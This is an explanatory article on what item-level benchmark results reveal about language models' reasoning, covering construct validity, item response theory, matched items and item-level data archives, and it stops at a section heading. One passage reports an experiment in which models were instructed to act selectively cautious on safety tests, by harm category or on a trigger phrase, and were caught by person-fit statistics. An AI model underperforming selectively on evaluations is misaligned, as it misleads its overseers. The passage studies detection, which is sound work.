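# What a model's right and wrong answers on individual test items show about its reasoning skills, and when they mislead

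## What is a test item, and what does it mean to say that a model is good at a kind of reasoning?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. Developers and researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They usually publish a single number, the share of questions that a model answered correctly. Analysts use the fuller record of which questions each model got right and wrong to work out what kinds of problem a model can handle, and some go on to credit the model with a skill, such as deductive reasoning. Most of their methods come from psychology and education, where researchers have long had to decide what a test mark shows about the person who earned it.

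An item is one question or task in a test, scored on its own, usually as right or wrong. For example, an item might read, "Every crate in the shed is green. This crate is not green. Is it in the shed?" A model that answers "no" scores 1, and any other answer scores 0. The scores of every model on every item are called the item-level results, and a table of them with a row for each model and a column for each item is called a response matrix. In the fictional response matrix below, models X, Y and Z have each taken twelve items: four in deduction (D1 to D4, all like the crate example), four in arithmetic (A1 to A4) and four in spatial reasoning (S1 to S4).

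| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Model Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Model Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Deduction, arithmetic and spatial reasoning are categories, meaning groups of items that the test author put together by subject, task type or supposed skill. The ones and zeros do not rule out that D1 to D4 draw on several capacities, or that S1 to S4 draw on the same capacity as D1 to D4. A model's total score is the sum of its row, and X and Y tie at 7 although they solved different items.

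### Five readings of "good at deduction"

Suppose an analyst sees X's four out of four and writes that X is good at deduction. That sentence could carry any of these claims:

1. Model X got these deduction items right.
2. It would get similar items right.
3. It does better on deduction than the difficulty of the items explains.
4. A skill explains the success.
5. The skill carries over to other tasks.

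The table settles the first, provided the answer key is correct. The claim that X would get similar items right goes beyond the table. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for that inference. They are that the model is independent of the items, which rules out having trained on them; that the items are independent draws from one population of possible items; and that there are enough of them for the average score in the sample to be close to the average over the whole population. Four items are too few, because a model that solves only 70% of such puzzles would still get all four right about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The inference also depends on what "similar" covers. If all four items were written from the crate template, X's record is evidence about crate puzzles but little evidence about longer arguments.

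Four out of four also looks less impressive beside the other rows. Deduction was the easy part of this test. Together the three models got 9 of 12 deduction answers right, against 4 of 12 in arithmetic and 5 of 12 in spatial reasoning. A crude allowance for this predicts each model's share of right answers in a category from two averages:

expected share = model's overall share + category's overall share − share for the whole table

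For X on deduction this gives 7/12 + 9/12 − 18/36 = 10/12, or about 3.3 items out of four. X got all four, a surplus of two-thirds of an item. For Y on spatial items the expected share is 7/12 + 5/12 − 18/36 = 6/12, or two items out of four. Y got three, a surplus of one item, which makes its result more notable than X's. With so few items, both surpluses are weak evidence. Both would also change if a fourth model were added, because difficulty here is measured by how many of the tested models fail. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the chance of a right answer from a tested model's ability and an item's properties, makes the same kind of adjustment more carefully.

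Saying that a skill explains X's success is a different kind of claim from reporting its answers. A skill here is a capacity that would account for success on a range of items, including items outside the test. Other things could account for X's row. If the right answer to all four crate puzzles were "no", a model that habitually answered "no" would produce the same four ones. This is why testers have long distinguished performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying capacity they hope to learn about. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defended the study of attributes "evidenced by performance but distinct from it". They give the example of a mathematics test on which many students go wrong because they misread the questions, so their low marks are not good evidence that they lack mathematical skill.

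The last claim is that the skill carries over beyond the test. Someone who relies on X to check whether a contract clause follows from two others is at least implicitly making this claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, contrasts "passed 430 of 500 questions" with "has strong reasoning ability". More questions of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of how the model does on them, but wouldn't show that the result holds for differently worded items, other formats or the conditions of actual use.

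Each of the five claims requires evidence that the ones above it in the list do not, but the claims do not form a strict logical sequence. A surplus on four items can be a fluke that disappears on the next four, and a shortcut (a way to reach the right answer without the intended skill) can carry over to other tasks just as a skill can. Most disputes about what models can do concern the last two claims.

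### Constructs, and two ways for a test to miss them

In psychology, a construct is something that a test is meant to measure but that no one can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl define it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Deductive reasoning, anxiety and reading ability are all constructs. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a test result as a measure of the construct.

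Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two basic ways a test can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. A test of four crate puzzles leaves out arguments with "if" and "or", chains of several steps, and cases where nothing follows from the premises. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives a more obvious example, a "reasoning" benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic word problems.

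A test can also be too broad and measure something besides the construct. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance. Irrelevant features can make items harder, as when a test of subject knowledge uses prose so dense that poor readers fail it. They can also make items easier, as when a clue in the format gives the answer away or the test-taker already knows a passage that is supposed to be new. The same test can be both too narrow and too broad, so a deduction test may leave out half of deduction and still produce scores inflated by clues.

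Deciding what counts as irrelevant is harder than the definition suggests, and Messick called it "tricky and contentious". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards. Similarly, if X fails a deduction item because its premises run to three pages, one analyst will blame the reading load and another will say that keeping track of long premises is part of reasoning well. They need to agree on what they mean by deduction before more data can settle the disagreement.

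### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws. Some laws connect the construct to things people can observe, some connect it to other constructs, and others connect observations to each other. They called this a nomological network, from the Greek word for law, and required that at least some of its laws involve observations. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Researchers can use that correlation to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. If they claim that it measures proneness to anxiety, however, they have to consider other explanations, since it could measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established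 anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, unlike the explanation based on ambition.

On this view, anyone who claims that model X is good at deduction would have to state in advance what deduction should and should not correlate with. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this is the right approach for language models and sketches how to do it. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats narrow tasks such as syllogisms as components of broad abilities such as reasoning. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that two independently built syllogism tests agree. They would then combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether, across many models, it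 rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. A high score would be evidence that X is good at deduction only if the tests had passed these checks.

Freiesleben concedes that the theory describes human minds and may not fit language models. Some studies already suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which is not what the theory predicts. In such cases either the tests or the theory could be wrong, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. He would suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. A further problem, which he does not dwell on, is that correlations across models describe how models differ from one another and give only indirect evidence of how X got its four right answers.

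Messick argued that validity is a property of what test scores are taken to mean, not of the test itself, so the same twelve items can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to benchmarks. The analyst states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, and gathers evidence for and against each condition. One failed condition is enough to defeat the conclusion as stated, and the analyst then narrows it to what the evidence supports.

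Freiesleben and Zezulka try the procedure on ImageNet, a benchmark in which computer vision models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When other researchers built a new test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The benchmark therefore supports conclusions about which models classify images better, but not about how accurate they will be on new pictures. The deduction claim would probably have to be narrowed in a similar way, perhaps to "X beats Z on short syllogisms in English". The evidence could support that claim, though it is much weaker than the one the analyst wrote.

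Critics find this account too permissive. Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, and Denny Borsboom, among others, objected that validity then covers nearly everything. Freiesleben's objection is more relevant here. He argues that a procedure for checking inferences does little to help us say what deduction is. Kane accepted part of this criticism and held that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need support from a nomological network.

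Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. The definition does not involve correlations with other tests. Ramminger and Jacobs (2024), in *Primacy of theory*, relay two arguments for this position, which they describe as Borsboom's early view. First, if correlation were the standard, two highly correlated constructs would have to be the same construct. Second, a metre stick could not count as a valid measure of rods that all happen to be the same length, because without variation there is no correlation to compute.

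This is the most demanding standard for the deduction claim. X would have to contain something that is its capacity for deduction, and changes in that capacity would have to change the scores on D1 to D4. Anyone defending the claim would also need a theory of the steps by which the capacity produces an answer. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can meet this standard at present. Researchers who look inside language models have mostly traced narrow things, such as how a model handles addition or a particular place name, and nothing as broad as reasoning. But models allow experiments that human subjects do not. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, an experimenter can change a model's training and see whether the scores move as the causal claim predicts, though interventions that raise reasoning ability without changing anything else are rare.

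The causal and argument-based accounts of validity are less opposed than they may sound. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal view as an account of what validity is and the argument-based view as an account of how people come to know about it, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter combines the two in the same way. That seems right, with one qualification. An analyst who says that a skill explains a model's success is making a causal claim, so she needs some evidence about causes, however strong the correlations are. She doesn't need that evidence if she only predicts that X will probably solve the next syllogism.

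### What benchmark authors do

*Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence on how far benchmark authors consider these issues. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for machine learning venues and 2020 to 2024 for language processing venues. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer completed a 21-item questionnaire about what the benchmark measured, its tasks and scoring, and what its authors concluded.

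The team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice to check the coding. Average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate, so differences of a few percentage points in the results deserve little weight. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting to a conference.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. The appendix lists 225 contested cases and 203 widely agreed ones, so "about half" is the safest reading. Some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

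The appendix also shows that about four in five of the benchmarks came with separate scores for subsets of their items, such as topics or difficulty levels. Given the last figure, most category scores in this literature must lack any estimate of how much chance could have changed them, and the claim about similar items requires at least that estimate.

Bean and colleagues apply their own checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems whose creators offered it as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability". The creators attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count against it. They did not analyse the errors that models made. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, though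 contamination (the presence of test items in training data) has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating performance on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning".

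## Why can a pattern of right and wrong answers tell more than a total score?

OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B are language models that different developers adapted from the same base model. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a benchmark of 5,761 items in 24 tasks, OpenBuddy got 3,743 items right and Smaug 3,736. Both scores round to 65%, so the totals give a reader no reason to prefer either model. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the item-level results and found that each model does better on some tasks. OpenBuddy is better at picking the sentence whose adjectives are in the natural order, while Smaug is better at logical deduction puzzles that involve working out the order of three objects from clues.

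That would be useful to someone who wants a model for checking arguments, but a swap is weak evidence on its own. Two models with identical abilities would finish in opposite orders on any two tasks about half the time, by luck alone. Luo and colleagues also picked this pair from 1,348 models as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are. The size of the differences matters more, and another pair from the same data has very large ones. A variant of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model got 3,253 items right, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239.

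| Task | Phi, % right | DeepSeek, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | 92.0 | 56.0 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 82.8 | 54.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| Temporal sequences | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Object counting | 39.2 | 61.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.6 | 55.6 |
| All 24 tasks | 56.5 | 56.2 |

Each of these tasks has 250 items, so a 36-point gap is far too large to be due to luck, but its size doesn't show what caused it. Luo and colleagues link part of the difference between these two models to which answers happened to be correct.

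Phi alone was right on 1,086 items and DeepSeek alone on 1,072, for a total of 2,158 disagreements. That count doesn't by itself show how different their skills are, because two models guessing at random on yes/no questions would disagree on about half of them. Disagreements become informative when they cluster in particular kinds of item or when they recur.

A model's pattern of right and wrong answers does recur to a large extent, at least on safety benchmarks, where a "right" answer usually means refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared all 8,911 pairs among 134 models on eight such benchmarks. For 41 pairs, a 40-item test could not tell the two models apart by ability on any of the eight. Even those pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items out of about 5,000. Some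 of that disagreement is noise, since a model doesn't always repeat its own answers. But when the team collected new answers to 500 items from 16 online services and compared them with the earlier records, it correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind the services. The pattern therefore contains stable information that the total lacks, although recognising a model by its pattern does not by itself show what the model is good at.

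### Difficulty and discrimination

An analyst needs to know something about the items before interpreting a pattern of answers. Classical test theory, the older branch of test statistics, describes each item with two numbers computed from a response matrix. The first is difficulty, which is the share of models that got the item right, so a high difficulty index means an easy item.

The second number is discrimination, which measures how sharply an item separates models that are strong overall from those that are weak. It is the correlation, across models, between the score on the item and the total score on all the other items. Analysts leave the item out of the total because otherwise it would be partly correlated with itself.

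In the fictional table of models X, Y and Z, item D3 has a difficulty index of 2/3 because X and Y solved it and Z did not. X and Y each scored 6 on the other eleven items and Z scored 4, so success on D3 correlates perfectly with the score on the rest of the test, giving it a discrimination of 1. Item S2 has the same difficulty index, but its discrimination is −0.69 because Y and Z solved it while X, which has the best score on the rest of the test, failed. D1 has no discrimination value because all three models solved it, and a correlation requires some variation in the results. Three models are far too few for a real analysis.

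Both numbers depend on which models took the test, as do the surpluses computed earlier for X and Y. Item response theory (IRT) is meant to separate the properties of items from those of models by giving each model an ability and each item a difficulty on a common scale.

### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest version is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

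P is the chance that a given model gets a given item right. θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, with higher values meaning harder items, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly 50%. Each unit by which ability exceeds difficulty multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Software usually sets it at the average ability of the models in the data. The graph of P against ability is an S-shaped line called the item characteristic curve.

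The two-parameter model adds discrimination, written a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The larger a is, the steeper the curve, and the more a small difference in ability near the item's difficulty changes the chance of success. If a is small, the curve is nearly flat, so we learn little about ability from a right or wrong answer. The classical correlation describes the same property as a, but on a different scale.

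Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information the data hold about a model's ability, so two models with the same total on the same items get the same estimate, whichever items they solved. In the two-parameter model, a right answer on a sharply discriminating item counts for more, so the estimate depends on which items a model solved as well as how many. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the Rasch model's assumption that all items discriminate equally and rejected it on each of their eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the most discriminating items had discrimination values roughly ten times those of the least discriminating.

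Neither formula allows for lucky guesses. A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and a strong model may fail an item for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a four-parameter version, with a floor for guessing and a ceiling below 100%. Fitted to the answers of 12 models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items, it predicted held-out answers better than simpler versions did. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found little benefit from the extra parameters. The two studies may disagree because several of Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple-choice, while models answer most safety items in free text. Twelve models also provide only twelve right-or-wrong results per item, which is very little data for estimating four parameters.

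All these versions assume that a single ability accounts for the differences between models, and this matters more here than the number of parameters. Under that assumption, the model with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. The formulas therefore cannot account for both Phi's lead on adjective order and DeepSeek's lead on geometric shapes. They are useful partly because they show what the results would look like if the total score captured all the differences between models.

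### Departures from the expected result

Suppose a model has ability 1, every item has discrimination 1, the deduction items have difficulty 0 and the spatial items have difficulty 2. The chance of a right answer is then

- 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 73% on a deduction item
- 1 / (1 + e^1) = 27% on a spatial item

A table of category scores would show a gap of 46 points, which comes entirely from the items because the calculation used the same ability throughout. Many readers would wrongly conclude from the table that the model reasons well deductively and poorly about space.

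The gap also changes as the model improves. At ability 3, the same formula gives 95% and 73%, a gap of 22 points. A developer comparing the two versions would see spatial reasoning rise by 46 points and deduction by 22, and might conclude that spatial reasoning had improved more, even though the model had improved equally at both.

A model has a real strength in a category only if it does better there than its ability and the items' difficulty predict. To measure the difference, the analyst adds up P, the predicted chance of a right answer, over the category's items to get the expected number of right answers, then subtracts that from the actual number. Luck alone typically moves the result by about one standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) over the same items.

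Suppose the test has 40 items of each kind, and the model gets 29 deduction items and 18 spatial items right. A model with an ability of 1 would get 29.2 and 10.8 right on average. The deduction result almost exactly matches the prediction, but the spatial result is 7.2 items higher. The standard deviation for the spatial items is 2.8, so this surplus is about two and a half times the typical variation from luck. The model's notable strength is therefore spatial reasoning, even though it got only 45% of those items right, compared with 73% in deduction.

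This works only if the ability of 1 comes from other data, such as a separate set of items. If the analyst estimates ability from these same 80 items, the 18 spatial successes pull the estimate up to about 1.45. The expected number of correct answers becomes 32.4 for deduction and 14.6 for spatial reasoning, so the same answers now show a deficit of 3.4 in deduction and a surplus of 3.4 in spatial reasoning. Under the Rasch model, the differences between observed and expected scores always sum to zero across the items used to estimate ability. A profile from a single test can therefore show that a model is better at one skill than another, given the difficulty of the items, but not whether the first is a strength or the second a weakness.

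The cruder adjustment used earlier, based on row and column averages, can predict impossible results. If a model averages 90% overall, a category averages 90%, and the whole table averages 50%, the model's expected score in that category is 90 + 90 − 50 = 130%. The logistic formula always gives a value between 0 and 100%.

Luo and colleagues tested whether such departures in real data are more than noise. They extended the Rasch model by placing AI models and items on a two-dimensional map, where a model's chance of answering an item correctly falls with the distance between them, so two models of equal ability can succeed on different items. They then hid a tenth of the answers from 100 models and tried to predict them from the rest. The comparison model had no map, but it already gave each AI model its own level for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still improved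 the predictions in all ten selections of hidden answers. The typical probability given to the answer that occurred rose from about 70% to about 72%. So there is systematic structure even within tasks, but not much once the task and the correct answer are known.

A pattern of answers can also reveal unusual behaviour in a single model. Statisticians compute a person-fit statistic, which compares a test-taker's whole pattern of answers with the pattern expected at its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a poor fit even if its total is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with unusual caution during a safety test, sometimes only in the category of harm where they were weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. This selective caution barely moved the ability estimates. At a threshold that would also flag 10% of normal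 models, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs that targeted a category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious on every item, because an even shift across all items looks much like a different ability.

### Matched items

Items in different categories usually differ in more than the skill they are meant to test. Adjective-order questions and deduction puzzles differ in length, wording, number of answer options and probably in how often similar text appeared in training. Any of these differences could produce a surplus in one category. The difficulty adjustment doesn't help, because it removes only what makes an item hard for models in general, not what makes it hard for this model in particular. The risk of a misleading surplus is greater if the analyst forms the categories after looking at the results, because with enough ways to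 group the items, some group will show a surplus by chance.

Matched items avoid much of this. The test author writes two versions of each item that differ in a single demand, and decides on that difference before any model takes the test. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, did this with 500 problems about family relations. One version uses ordinary words: Ben is a parent of Eric, Julia and Ben are siblings, so what is Julia to Eric? The other defines invented words first ("nuk" for parent of, "wug" for siblings) and then states the same facts with them. Both versions have the answer "aunt". If a model's skill at combining relations did not depend on vocabulary, it should do equally well on both. Four models answered without writing out any reasoning:

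| Model | Ordinary words, % right | Invented words, % right | Solved only with ordinary words | Solved only with invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 203 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 135 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 64 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 32 | 5 |

Only the last two columns show which version is easier for a model, because in the other pairs it solved both versions or neither. If wording made no difference, the pairs in those columns should split about evenly, like coin tosses. For Qwen3.8-Max they split 32 to 5, which would happen by luck less than once in 100,000 times. McNemar's test is a standard way to calculate this.

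Qwen3.8-Max got more than 95% of all the questions right, so its total score would not have revealed the problem. The two versions share the same people, family tree and answer, so none of these can explain the gap. That leaves far fewer possible explanations than comparing adjective order with deduction does.

The versions with invented words are also longer, require the reader to look up definitions, and sometimes give the facts in a different order. Pashby therefore attributes the effect to all the differences in presentation together. He also can't say whether the models fail at combining relations or at translating the invented words first. Part of the gap for Qwen3.8-27B arose because only 253 of its 500 answers to the invented-word versions were on the list of accepted family terms, against 394 for the ordinary ones. The gap also nearly closed for three of the models when they could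 write up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before answering. So the experiment supports only the conclusion that these models' success at kinship problems depends on wording when they have to answer at once.

IRT gives a formal reason why matching is powerful. In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is θ − b. If two versions of an item share the difficulty b, and the model has ability θ₁ in one condition and θ₂ in the other, the difference between them is

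(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

Comparing answers to the same question cancels out its difficulty, so nobody has to estimate it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this to compare how well models answer the same multiple-choice questions in different languages, assuming that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty.

That assumption often fails for individual items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for differential item functioning, where an item is harder or easier for one group than the group's overall level explains. In MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, 48.3% of items differed significantly in difficulty even after the analysis allowed for the overall difference between each language and English. So did 31.8% of items in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Across both benchmarks, the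 average shift was enough to change the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. One matched pair can therefore mislead badly. An average over hundreds of pairs is safer unless the shifts all run in the same direction, in which case the pairs may differ in more than the demand the author meant to change.

### OpenEval and the quality of individual items

All of these methods need item-level results from many models, but evaluators usually discard these results after computing the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, presents OpenEval, an archive meant to change this. It holds more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to more than 160,000 items. That is an average of about 67 responses per item, so most models have not taken most items. Each dataset has results from between 11 and 252 models. Each record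 keeps the original question, the exact input the model received, its settings, its response and the scores.

The OpenEval team used the archive to compare MMLU with a revised version, MMLU-Pro. The designers of MMLU-Pro added wrong options and had experts review the items to make the test harder and less noisy. The team computed classical difficulty and discrimination for 567 MMLU items, using answers from 66 models released before November 2023, and for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, using answers from 72 models released after June 2024.

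Many of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items were easy for these models. On 373 of them, at least 80% of the models, but not all, answered correctly. Every model got the same score on another 22 items, so those items add the same amount to every total and don't help compare the models.

MMLU-Pro items discriminated better on average. When the team sorted items into five bands by difficulty, MMLU-Pro had the higher average discrimination in every band, and the difference was clear in three. This fits the designers' aim, but different models took the two benchmarks, and that may account for part of the difference.

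Fewer than 20% of the models were right on each of the 144 items that made up the hardest quarter of the MMLU set. These items had an average discrimination of −0.02, so success on them had practically no connection with being a good model. Random guessing gives about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so many of these items probably led models to a particular wrong option or were too hard for all of them. Right answers on these items therefore mostly reflect luck rather than exceptional ability.

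For three MMLU items, the team also sorted the models into six groups by their score on the rest of the benchmark and plotted how each group did on the item. On item 496, which has a discrimination of 0.84, stronger groups did better, as they should. On items 55 and 374, whose discrimination is near zero or negative, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse than weaker models.

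An item that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a misleading cue. It may also be a good item that measures something the rest of the test neglects. In the fictional table, S2 has a negative discrimination because X, the best model on the other items, gets it wrong, which could reflect a real weakness in X's spatial reasoning. OpenEval also mentions this possibility. If an editor deletes every item with low discrimination, results on the remaining items will be more consistent, partly because the editor has removed evidence that models have different strengths. A low value is a good reason to read an item before deciding whether to delete it.

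The ranking of items is fairly stable across different choices of models. To check this, the team enlarged the MMLU-Pro sample to 122 models and drew 1,000 random samples of 72 from it. On average, the new difficulty values correlated 0.99 with the original ones, and the new discrimination values 0.97. Leaving out the models from any one of the five largest developers also made little difference. A single item's discrimination is less certain. Its 90% interval is about 0.23 wide on average, so an item with an estimate of −0.05 could easily have a slightly positive true value. These checks cover only MMLU-Pro, not the three MMLU items.

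Other analyses have used the same archive. In one, items from bAbI, a test of basic deduction, grouped together when they had the same correct answer. Another found four dimensions in MMLU-Pro that cut across its school subjects.

### Should evaluators publish item-level results?

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing results on individual items mainly because outsiders cannot check a claim about a model's abilities from an average. For example, newer models tend to score higher on MMLU-Pro than older ones did on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's designers meant it to be harder. The cause could be better models, a test that has become too easy, or contamination, and the averages alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Regulators and buyers also cannot tell from an average how a model does on cases like their own.

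Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, already publishes a dataset of detailed results for each of many models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The comparison of OpenBuddy and Smaug uses results from that leaderboard, and it also shows why the OpenEval team wants a common standard as well as more uploads. Luo and colleagues could not determine which version of each model had produced the answers. Their BBH records show whether a model was right but not what it answered, which makes its mistakes harder to explain.

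The most serious objection is that publishing items makes contamination more likely. The OpenEval team replies that secrecy has drawbacks too, since developers can more easily filter test items out of training data if they know what the items are, and outsiders can look for suspicious patterns only if they have the responses. As compromises, the team suggests that evaluators could hold back some items permanently, give access only to registered researchers, or publish after a delay.

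The reply is convincing for benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions have been public for years, but less so for new or private tests. Filtering depends on the goodwill of developers, who benefit from high scores, and the team concedes that nobody has yet shown how well its proposed safeguards work. Owners of private tests could also publish each model's right-or-wrong marks without the questions. Anyone could then compute difficulty, discrimination and departures from expected results, but they couldn't find out why a model failed a particular item.

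A second objection is that sharing responses takes extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they would not need to run any model again, but they would have to convert, check and upload the files. The OpenEval team offers a common format and conversion software to reduce this work. It acknowledges that the larger burden falls on whoever maintains the shared archive, which needs storage, corrections and steady funding long after the papers are published.

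## How are items sorted into skills and turned into a profile of a model?

Model X failed three of the four spatial items in the fictional table, which looks like a weakness in spatial reasoning. But if those three items also involved adding up distances, the weakness could just as well be in arithmetic, where X failed two of four items. A category score therefore depends on how analysts sort the items. They can keep the test's original labels, have a language model name the skills, arrange the items in a tree, or rate how much of each ability an item requires. Some then fit a statistical model that turns the sorted items into a skill profile, with an estimate for each skill.

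### Labels from the test's authors

Benchmark authors' labels require no extra work, and they exist before any model is tested, so nobody can have chosen them to fit the results. But an author usually gives each item only one label, and because different authors use different labels, it is hard to pool items from several benchmarks.

The labels can also be wrong about what the items require. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team, a research group that rates the demands of test items, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the abilities they measure according to its ratings. It scored each benchmark on how well the two lists matched, apparently as the percentage of abilities on either list that were on both. Nine of the 14 scored 0%, and the highest score was 40%, for a set of science problems called SciBench.

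A score of 0% may be less serious than it sounds. In the group's earlier paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) faulted a benchmark if its items did not cover a wide range of demand for the ability it was meant to test. Several tests of reasoning about time did not meet this standard because their items all made similar demands, but such a test can still show whether a model copes with that one level. The same paper describes a more serious problem with a civil service examination intended as a test of logical reasoning. Its items also make considerable demands on nearly every other ability that the team rated, so a low score could come from poor comprehension or missing knowledge.

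### Skills named from a solution

The skills a question requires often become clear only when someone solves it. So in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o solve each item step by step and name the skill it used in each step. GPT-4o gave each skill several names, from broad to narrow, such as "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". All the items that share a skill name, from any benchmark, form a skill slice.

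The team processed about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, most of which combine pictures and text, and obtained 128,000 different skill names. Most were too rare to be useful, but 278 applied to at least 100 items each. Merging near-identical names raised that number to 332.

Three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other on these items. Yet Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. All three answered the same items in each slice, so the difficulty of a slice can't explain these gaps. But the gaps are among the largest in hundreds of slices, and the largest gaps are usually due partly to luck.

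To check the names, the team showed three models each item with a mixed list of skills, half of them GPT-4o's and half drawn at random from unrelated items. The models marked 94.1% of GPT-4o's skills as relevant, and people who checked a smaller sample of 640 skills marked 95.7%. The rate was about as high for items that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which matters because hard items are often the most interesting to analyse. The random skills were probably easy to reject, so the check would catch careless labels more easily than plausible but wrong ones.

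A model may also fail items in a skill's slice because it lacks a different skill. If problems about molar mass often involve converting units, a model that is bad at conversion will do badly on the molar mass slice. Moayeri and colleagues tried to isolate skills by turning single solution steps into short questions. For example, the step "The notes are B and E" became "What are the notes?" They wrote 20 such questions for each of 60 skills and asked each model every question five times, because a model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with low slice accuracy (the correlation was −0.675). So slice accuracy partly reflects the named skill, but with a correlation of that size, many individual slices could still mislead.

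### Trees of capabilities

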